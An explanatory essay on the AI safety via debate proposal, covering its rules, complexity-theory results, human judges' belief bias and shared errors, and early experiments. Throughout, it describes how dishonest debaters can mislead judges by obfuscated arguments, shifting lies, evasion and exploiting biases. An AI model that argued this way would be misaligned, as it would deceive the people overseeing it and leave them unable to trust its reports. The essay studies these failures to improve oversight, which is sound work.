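# Where AI safety debate may fail on harder tasks, and the human experiments proposed to test it

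## What is debate, and why might it help people judge work beyond their own ability?

Debate is a method for training and checking AI systems. Two systems argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which was more truthful and useful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly.

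Developers often train a model by having people rate its outputs and rewarding it for high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. For some tasks, such as labelling photographs, people can demonstrate the right answer, which is better than rating outputs. For others, such as getting a robot to do a backflip, they cannot do the task themselves but can recognise success. Debate is meant for tasks where people can neither do the work nor tell whether a system has done it well. Developers could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may be mistaken, so someone has to be able to answer them, and someone has to be able to respond to that answer. In a debate, this exchange continues until a person can decide who is right.

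In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the present-day example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics about different subgroups and then write up only the most surprising one. The paper could look fine, and even an expert would find it very hard to judge the work as a whole.

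AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. The voting methods aim to make the models' answers more accurate, and no judge has to choose between rival arguments.

### The rules and the central claim

The game that Irving and colleagues describe has five steps.

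1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The suggested instruction for the judge is to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. In the game itself, debaters choose their own answers, but experimenters testing it usually assign sides so that one debater must defend a wrong answer. After training, users need only the answers from step 2 and can skip the argument.

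In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether a better place exists. Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards it because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's confidence is a bad guide to when to stop. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would never have heard about the passport problem, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have rejected Bali without learning that the passport could be expedited.

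Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If Alice invents a passport problem, Bob can refute it with one true sentence, while Alice has to invent something else to defend it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter, so it may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the claim fails, the most successful debaters would be those who trick or confuse the judge, or drag the debate out for ever.

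If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will be honest at Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Alice always opens with a second-rate destination and Bob always names the best one. Alice loses, and she would do better to open with the best destination herself, so this pair is not an equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) turns this hope into a standard for judging a protocol (the rules of a debate), which succeeds if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

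Developers would look for an equilibrium through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. One copy of the model plays Alice, another plays Bob, and training reinforces the arguments that win. As the model gets better at spotting mistakes, so does its opponent, and it has to make fewer of them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human Go player through self-play. Unlike Go, debate has no rules that determine the winner, so training depends on the judge's verdict. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that no theory guarantees that self-play will arrive at optimal play or at correct statements.

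To test whether having an opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues use consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues to the judge for one of two answers. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from which answer the consultant recommends and has to go by the argument. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model that knows more than its raters may learn to sound right without being right. This probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, make this point about their own comparisons, since real advisers do not argue for the wrong answer half the time.

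### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

A complete case for Alaska over Bali would cover the weather in both places, the beaches, the cost, the time of year, and every objection to each of these points. It forms a tree, with the question at the root and a branch for each possible reply. If every statement has ten plausible replies, there are a million possible sequences of six statements. A debate follows only one of them, so the judge reads just six statements.

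The judge can learn from the single path because skilled debaters chose it. If Alice's answer is wrong, some reply exposes the error, and Bob wins by finding it. So if Bob makes his best reply and Alice defeats it, the judge can infer that his other replies would have done no better. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't tell which moves were good, but can count the score at the end, and the winner is likely to be the stronger player. The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob is too weak to find the decisive reply, Alice's win doesn't show that his other replies would have failed.

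Some of the rules protect this inference, though they would be obnoxious in ordinary conversation. A debater who changes answer halfway loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob argues for Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, the judge should give Bob the win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A debater also only has to refute one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. Both rules stop a debater from switching to a new line of argument whenever the current one goes badly.

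Debaters can find the disputed step in a long chain of reasoning by repeatedly halving it. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps. She states what she has established by the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. She then does the same for that half, and after ten halvings they are arguing about one step. Irving and colleagues are less sure about arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece proves little. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can challenge a point only for being overconfident, and they say such debates need testing before anyone relies on them.

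### From P to PSPACE

To study how far debate could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, and used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. H takes as input a question q and anything the debaters have said, and outputs true or false. It must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The debaters can have any amount of computing power.

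With no help at all, H can answer the problems in the class P, those that some program solves in polynomial time.

Now let one AI system propose a solution x, which H checks. H can then settle the problems in NP, those whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time once someone supplies them. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, has a good example: find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone hands over a list of 300 names, checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs. (Whether NP really contains more than P is still unproved. Fortnow believes that it does and does not expect to live to see a proof.)

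With an opponent added, Alice proposes x, Bob replies with y, and H decides who wins. Alice can win exactly when there is some x such that, for every y, H decides in her favour, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). H might not be able to check x without help, because a flaw could be anywhere in it, but Bob has an incentive to point it out. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge decide questions one level higher in what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

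If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula with a polynomial-time check at the end, and a debate plays that formula out turn by turn. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps if a description of its state stays small.

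For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split every count between the two halves of its range, and Bob then names the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
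| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to claiming that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but the counts for her two halves must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to challenge. If she had said six and split it truthfully at each stage, Bob would have had to dispute a true count every time and would have lost.

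The judge's work hardly grows as the question gets bigger. When the question covers all numbers of up to 200 binary digits (about 60 ordinary digits), the debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge does some addition and tests one number. Bob needs far more computation, because he must know the true counts to tell which half is false. The theorem assumes he can find them, although the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^100 steps, a number with 31 digits.

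Theorists have long known that a single powerful but untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why human supervision still needs a second debater. The single-system proofs work only when the task has a precise mathematical definition, and human judgement has none. A person can answer a question, but nobody can write out the rule that produced the answer. When a problem involves queries to such a black box, the single-system results fail in general, and competition between debaters is a way to restore efficient checking.

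Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge's share can be smaller still, measured by how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. In their construction, Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation and Bob points to one entry that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, that entry and its two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million logic gates. They prove that for every problem a debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits, again assuming all-powerful debaters.

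### What the proof assumes

Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy, and they do not expect real systems to solve everything in the class. Their proof relies on four assumptions:

- The judge makes no errors. H can do only a limited amount of work, but it gets everything it checks right.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power.
- Every statement is short enough for the judge to read, which in the theory means of polynomial length.
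- Each step in the disputed process is deterministic, so that the same starting point always leads to the same result.

The need for deterministic steps is the least obvious of these. Suppose the debate is about how a simulation turns out after a thousand steps, each involving chance. Alice can pick the chance outcomes that suit her. If she claims that a coin landed heads a thousand times in a row, Bob has no single toss to object to, because each is plausible on its own, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. In theory, writing the random numbers into the question fixes this, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

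### Three ways for a task to become harder

Three kinds of difficulty are worth distinguishing when asking whether debate scales to harder tasks, because they challenge different assumptions.

An answer can be too large to read. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Nobody has to read all those lines, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Gasarch (2026) made this point in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* about an earlier batch of AI-written proofs. Most large answers can't be checked by computer in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a long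 legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions.

When an answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can show the judge small pieces of it. This relies on the assumption about short statements, because the decisive flaw has to fit into a passage that the judge can take in. The passage also has to be genuine, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss that the judge never sees. The debate itself can also become too long for the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. That is enough in theory, but they suspect that real people would make more mistakes under this limit.

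Experimenters can fairly easily imitate work that is too large for a judge to read by giving the debaters a text and hiding it from the judge, which creates an information gap. Kenton and colleagues object that future AI systems will probably also differ from people in skills such as mathematical and logical reasoning, and that hiding a text does not reproduce this capability gap.

A task can also depend on concepts that the judge doesn't understand. The debaters may narrow a dispute over a vast proof to a single inference of a dozen words, and the judge may still not know what half of the words mean. This strains the assumption that the judge makes no errors. A real judge may misread the inference, or may fall back on belief bias and rate the argument by whether its conclusion already seemed true. A majority vote among several judges can remove many scattered mistakes, but not systematic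 ones that most of the judges share. According to *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, both the institute's own outline of a safety argument for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

Finally, the debaters themselves may be unable to check every step. This breaks the assumption of unlimited computing power, and the problem would remain even with a perfect judge who had only short statements to read. In the prime-counting game, a Bob who cannot carry out 2^100 steps may not know which half of the range to dispute. The same difficulty can arise in ordinary reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach a conclusion by a short route of its own, while the version a person could judge is too long for the model to write down. Having two equally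 strong debaters is not enough either. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion, with a few flaws that neither debater can locate. Bob may then be sure that Alice is wrong but unable to show the judge a flaw.

Judging the work of Li and colleagues' social-science agent could involve all of these difficulties at once: code too long to read, statistics the judge never learned, and hundreds of small decisions that no opponent has time to redo. If a trial showed that debate helps with long code, we would still know little about whether it helps with the other two.

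## Can people judge arguments they only partly understand?

A judge can pick the wrong winner even when both debaters are excellent and never say anything too long for the judge to read. The first worries Irving and colleagues list about debate are that people judging it may believe whatever they want to hear and may not understand the arguments. The PSPACE theorem doesn't help with either worry, because it assumes a judge who makes no mistakes.

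### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias, or judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, affects people even when the argument is only three sentences long. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students four short passages written like current-affairs articles, on topics such as police dogs and smoking. Each passage contained two premises. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion followed. The table shows the smoking version of each problem, slightly reworded, with results for all topics combined.

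| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Is it believable? | Students who said it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | Yes | No | 46% |
| Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 92% |
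| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | No | No | 8% |

The premises in the third row could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Students accepted this invalid argument exactly as often as the valid one in the first row.

Clearer instructions did not remove the effect. In a later experiment, Evans and colleagues stressed to 32 students that they should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but the students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions. In recordings of students thinking aloud, they accepted 54% of these arguments even when they reasoned carefully from the premises to the conclusion.

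Training may not help much. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona, Macchi and colleagues (2019) asked people whether "all roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers fade" and "all roses fade". It doesn't, but only 4% of untrained participants and 10% of trained ones got this right. AI judges might not avoid the problem either, since *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports a similar bias in language models.

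### The premise that nobody disputes

Nobody pointed out the gap in the argument to these students, whereas Bob would in a debate. But Irving and colleagues noticed that a judge's false belief could survive even a good debate, because a debate focuses on the points the debaters disagree on. If the judge wrongly rejects something that both debaters accept, the debate may never address it.

For example, suppose the judge is deciding how to travel to a distant wedding, and safety matters most. The judge believes driving is safer than flying. Alice recommends driving, while Bob recommends flying and mentions that it is much safer per mile. Alice knows this is true, and if she denied it, Bob could show the judge the accident figures. So she doesn't dispute it and argues about the weather forecast instead. Bob answers every point about the weather, but the judge still thinks driving is safer and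 picks Alice.

Bob could have spent a turn on the accident figures anyway, but he would have needed to know what the judge believed. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe an informal trial that failed for this reason. Two debaters argued about whether two complexity classes, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The mistake would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater never realised the judge had made it. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions during the debate.

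Questions help only if the judge knows what to ask, and someone who is sure that driving is safer has no reason to ask about it. Skilled debaters would also learn to exploit belief bias. Irving and colleagues think this could help or hurt, depending on whether it is easier to reduce a judge's bias or to increase it. Experiments with syllogisms can't show which is easier. Researchers have since run debates on contested claims with judges who already held strong opinions.

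### Checking one step of a very long proof

Sometimes the judge has no opinion because the subject is completely unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in these statements mean, so the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a single inference:

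1. The free functor from sets to groups is a left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. Every forgetful functor is unique.
3. Every left adjoint is unique.
4. So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

These terms come from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and the judge is not supposed to know them. If both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice denies the fourth, the judge can see from the pattern alone that she is wrong. Alice can't then reject statement 2 instead, because she began by saying where the first mistake was.

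Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, with good reason, because the pattern works only if the judge reads "unique" correctly each time. Statement 2 has to mean that there is only one forgetful functor of the relevant kind, and statement 3 that a functor has only one left adjoint. The same pattern fails in this argument: Rex is a puppy of the national champion, there is only one national champion, every puppy is unique, so Rex is the champion's only puppy. The mistake is easy to see because everyone knows that "every puppy is unique" means that no two are alike. A judge who has never heard of left adjoints lacks that kind of knowledge. Bob or Alice can explain which reading is correct, but if they disagree about that too, the judge has to settle a dispute about the meaning of a technical term.

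Belief bias should be weaker when the words are unfamiliar, because few people hold beliefs about functors as strong as those they hold about cigarettes. The judge may still have an opinion about the whole proof, for instance because its author is famous.

### Reading through a small window

Even if the judge can check every step, the whole debate may be too long to keep in mind. Irving and colleagues describe a debate of 100 statements in which the judge understands only three at a time, first statements 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on, for a total of 98 overlapping groups.

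People can judge an argument they only partly understand if each statement repeats whatever the later ones depend on. In the prime-counting game, the judge can forget everything earlier and consider only the count now in dispute, how Alice splits it and which half Bob challenges.

Ordinary arguments are harder to check in pieces because contradictory statements can be far apart. Suppose Alice says in statement 7 that two companies signed a contract in March, but in statement 62 she assumes they signed it in May. No window shows the judge both statements. Bob has to notice the contradiction and quote both statements together, and the judge has to be able to trust that he quoted them accurately.

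The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of windows. If a judge handles each window correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the judge has only a 37% chance of getting through all 98 windows without one. The 99% is only an illustration, since Irving and colleagues give no error rates.

### Combining many weak pieces of evidence

Many real conclusions don't rest on a single decisive step. A case for Alaska might consist of 30 small considerations, none of which would persuade anybody on its own.

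Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple mathematical version of this problem. The answer to a question depends on a set of facts. The debaters take turns revealing facts, up to N each, and can't lie about them. The judge starts with accurate background probabilities and updates them correctly, but can consider at most 2N facts. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can reveal them all, and the judge reaches the correct answer. If it depends on even one more, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

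When pieces of evidence are independent, each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Suppose the odds start even, 30 facts each double the odds of the true answer, and three facts each divide them by eight. All the evidence together favours the truth by 2^30 to 8^3, or about two million to one. But if each debater can reveal only three facts, the judge sees a factor of 8 for the truth and a factor of 512 against it, and ends up favouring the wrong answer by 64 to 1, even though neither debater has said anything false.

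Debaters in this model can only reveal facts, but in the debates Irving and colleagues have in mind, Alice could say, "There are 30 facts like this, and together they outweigh Bob's three." Bob could then challenge any part of her summary, and they would argue about that part alone. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as independent evidence does, because the logarithms of the odds add up. They are not sure it works in general.

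Suppose Alice's 30 facts are 30 newspaper reports, and all the reporters spoke to the same eyewitness. Any one report alone would double the odds, so Bob can't say that Alice has overstated any of them. Her mistake was to multiply them together as if they were independent. To expose it, Bob has to persuade the judge that 30 reports from one witness are worth little more than one, which is a point about probability and not about any particular report. Most people would follow him, but Irving and colleagues worry about cases where combining the evidence correctly requires methods that the judge, or perhaps any living person, doesn't yet understand. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound.

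Experimenters can look for signs that a debate has failed. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate has not settled the question. Both tests are worth running, but neither would catch the failure in the debate with 30 weak facts, because speaking order does not affect the result and the judge moves steadily towards the wrong answer after the opening exchange.

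### Does debate amplify the judge's weaknesses?

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, and conjecture that it makes judges above some threshold of ability better and judges below it worse. They reason that if a biased judge is willing to change their mind when the bias is pointed out, an honest debater can win by pointing it out, and the verdicts may be less biased than the judge would have been alone. But if the judge is happy to hear the bias confirmed, training will teach the debaters to confirm it, because they learn from the verdicts.

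The prime-counting game shows how one mistaken belief can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Suppose a judge can tell whether any number from 0 to 15 is prime, except that they think 15 is prime. If Alice falsely says there are seven primes, she can count 15 as the extra one, and the judge will side with her when Bob disputes it. If she truthfully says six, Bob can dispute the half containing 15 at every stage and win. The judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers but gets the total wrong every time, because skilled debaters steer the dispute to 15.

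Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, based on the PSPACE theorem, that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do. That seems too optimistic for human judges. The theorem shows that a judge with limited time is good enough if they make no errors, but it doesn't establish how many errors, or what kinds, a judge can make and still be good enough.

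Irving and Askell themselves call the threshold "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. The region between clearly good and clearly bad judges could be very large, in which case many people might fall inside it. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would be inadequate for many of them. A judge who did well in debates about physics might then do badly in debates about ethics, and we could learn little about one subject from a test in the other. They also don't know whether people are above the threshold, if there is one. Researchers have since looked for one using AI judges of different strengths.

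### Would more judges help?

Irving and colleagues' first suggestion for dealing with weak judges is a majority vote. The classic argument for this is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several judges choose between two answers, each is right with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right, and its chance falls toward zero.

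Majority voting has a threshold at 50% individual accuracy, above which the majority is right more often than a single judge and below which it is right less often. With 11 judges, a correct majority needs at least six correct votes. If each judge is right with probability p, the probability of this is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such judges it would be right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time.

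Voting corrects most mistakes that judges make independently. If three judges read each window of the long debate, and each independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, the majority has a 97% chance of getting all 98 windows right, compared with 37% for a single judge.

Adding more judges doesn't help when most of them share the same false belief. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time overall. On 80% of questions nothing misleads the judges, and each is right 70% of the time. On the other 20%, most of them hold the same false belief, and each is right only 20% of the time. A majority vote of 11 judges would get about 92% of the first kind right but only about 1% of the second, which is worse than a single judge would do. Adding more judges would move the overall figure towards 80% but never above it.

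Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the independence and the competence such theorems need are in basic tension, and these invented numbers illustrate that tension. On the misleading questions alone, the judges' votes can be independent, but the judges do worse than a coin toss. Across all the questions, they do better than a coin toss on average, but they tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

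Judges of one debate also share its transcript. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem fails when jurors learn about the truth only through the same evidence, as they arguably do in every courtroom. If Bob forgot the decisive reply, none of the 11 judges will see it. Having another hundred judges read the same transcript wouldn't fix this, but running the debate again might.

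Judges could discuss an argument instead of voting separately. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, one study found that 9% of people succeeded alone and 70% in groups. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite this result and test whether discussion also reduces belief bias. They had 119 Argentinian students judge syllogisms alone and 120 others do so in groups of three to five. The groups were correct on 81% of valid arguments, compared with 68% for individuals, but on only about 50% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 61% for individuals.

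The second result is less certain than it looks because Massolo and colleagues counted every group member as a separate data point, although each group gave one agreed answer. In a follow-up study, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Still, they found no sign that discussion helps with these arguments. They explain this by suggesting that people look for a counterexample when they dislike a conclusion and for supporting cases when they like it. If everyone in the group likes the conclusion, nobody looks for a counterexample. In a debate, Bob's job is to find one, so a panel that shares a bias would probably gain more from a good opponent than from more members.

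### Admitting that a question can't be settled

A judge doesn't have to settle every question, as long as the debate makes clear which ones the judge can't settle. "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," write Irving and colleagues. They would tell judges to reward a debater for saying that a question can't be answered only if the debater can defend this against the opponent, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody can know.

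In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could defeat her only by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska puts in doubt.

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise with a small game. Alice wants the final score to be as high as possible and Bob wants it as low as possible. The question is whether the score under perfect play is at most 4, and the debate has room for only two moves, one by each player. They consider two versions of the game:

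- In one version, Bob can answer Alice's move by ending the game with a score of 4 or 2. Some lines of play last longer, but he can avoid them. The answer is therefore yes, two moves are enough to prove it, and Alice can't successfully claim that the question is undecided.
- In the other version, Alice can move to a position where Bob must either end the game with a score of 10 or let it continue to a third move. A score of 10 would be even worse for him, so he lets it continue, and the debate runs out of moves. Perfect play would have led to a score of 5, so the true answer is no. The debate is too short to establish that, but Alice has shown that two moves can't settle the question.

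The same test works for longer games. Alice says that a game will take more than 100 moves and then plays to delay, while Bob plays to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, her plea of ignorance fails. It isn't enough for her to show that a very long game is possible. In Go, for example, researchers have constructed artificial games that last more than 10^47 moves, but professional games rarely last more than 400.

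On some questions, debaters do best to claim uncertainty even when they know the answer. Kovařík and Carey give an example that amounts to asking whether an odd number of switches are on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. The odds stay even until the judge has seen every switch, so if there are more switches than one debater can reveal, the best answer for both debaters is 50%. Kovařík and Carey count this as an error, since the debaters know the truth, but it is fairly harmless because it doesn't give the user false confidence.

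It is hard to tell whether debaters admit ignorance too often. If they did so on almost every question, the people running the debates would notice that debate had become useless. But if they called a third of the questions unanswerable, they might be right. Checking would require knowing which of those questions a longer or better debate could have answered.

It is even harder to notice when debaters admit ignorance too rarely. This happens when Alice should say she can't answer, but Bob can't beat her by pointing this out. The judge may dislike inconclusive answers, or Bob may need more turns than he has to show that Alice can't answer the question. Alice then wins with a confident answer, and the transcript looks like that of any debate in which the better-supported answer won.

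## How can a dishonest debater win through evasion and ambiguous wording?

Some dishonest tactics work even on careful judges. One of the simplest is to keep changing the story. The first debate experiment, in 2018, measured how much this helps the dishonest debater.

Irving and colleagues ran the experiment with computer programs and MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its non-black pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six such pixels at random, and 48.2% when given four. In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns showing the judge one pixel each. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

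Irving and colleagues tried two sets of rules. Under the first, the dishonest side had to name its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge compared only that digit with the correct one. Under the second, the dishonest side did not name a digit and won if the judge preferred any of the nine wrong digits.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins when the lie is fixed | Honest side wins when the lie can change |
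|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Under the first set of rules, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the dishonest side the win if any of them worked, so in effect it always had the best lie for the image. Its only disadvantage was that it could not switch lies after seeing the honest side's pixels. Being able to switch gave the dishonest side another 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and 25.5 with four.

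Having the last move also mattered more when the dishonest side could change its lie. In four-pixel games with a changeable lie, the honest side won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first. With a fixed lie, it won 86.7% of games moving second and 83.8% moving first.

Being able to change their answer helps a dishonest debater a great deal, because the honest debater has to guard against nine possible digits with two or three pixels. It is easy to make a debater commit to a digit in advance, but in a conversation a debater can commit to a sentence and still change what it means.

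### Physics debates at OpenAI

In 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the idea in *Writeup* with an analogy. Suppose you hire a physicist to answer questions and pay according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This would encourage lazy and wrong answers. If some set of rules could get good answers out of the physicist, similar rules might work for an AI system that knows more than its trainers.

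The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not, so these debates had a capability gap as well as an information gap. The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but it preferred physics partly because the judge would have to cope with unfamiliar concepts. It avoided questions that the debaters couldn't explain. For example, videos show how a falling slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could explain why, so a debater could only have reported seeing it happen.

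At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters, and online workers, who tended to rush, judged the transcripts. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

The team decided that small improvements over a baseline were not enough. It set a target of more than 90% judge accuracy, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read the debate and decide. It also wanted participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage.

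Barnes and Christiano later screened the online judges with a short test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out anyone who might have solved the debate question without help. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for outsiders to play the dishonest side, preferably people who were "very good at argumentation and deception". By then, judges had five minutes to consider the final round.

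This work was informal, and Beth Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it. The team changed the rules whenever a debate failed, so its reports are good evidence of which tactics can work but not of how often they do. A dishonest win shows that a set of rules has a flaw, but an honest win shows less, because the person playing the dishonest side may have missed a strong strategy or given up too easily, as Michael and colleagues say of their own debates.

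### Dodging the question

In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater understood the question but stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a new question. After a few exchanges like this, judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

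A more attentive judge wouldn't fix this. Barnes disagreed when Filan suggested that the problem was human comprehension. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake in a problem you don't understand at all, close reading won't tell you which accusation to follow up. But the debaters know which mistake is real, so the rules can use their knowledge.

The team's remedy was recursion, which means starting a new round of debate about one disputed piece of the previous round. Barnes and colleagues used these rules:

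1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater either concedes an objection or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
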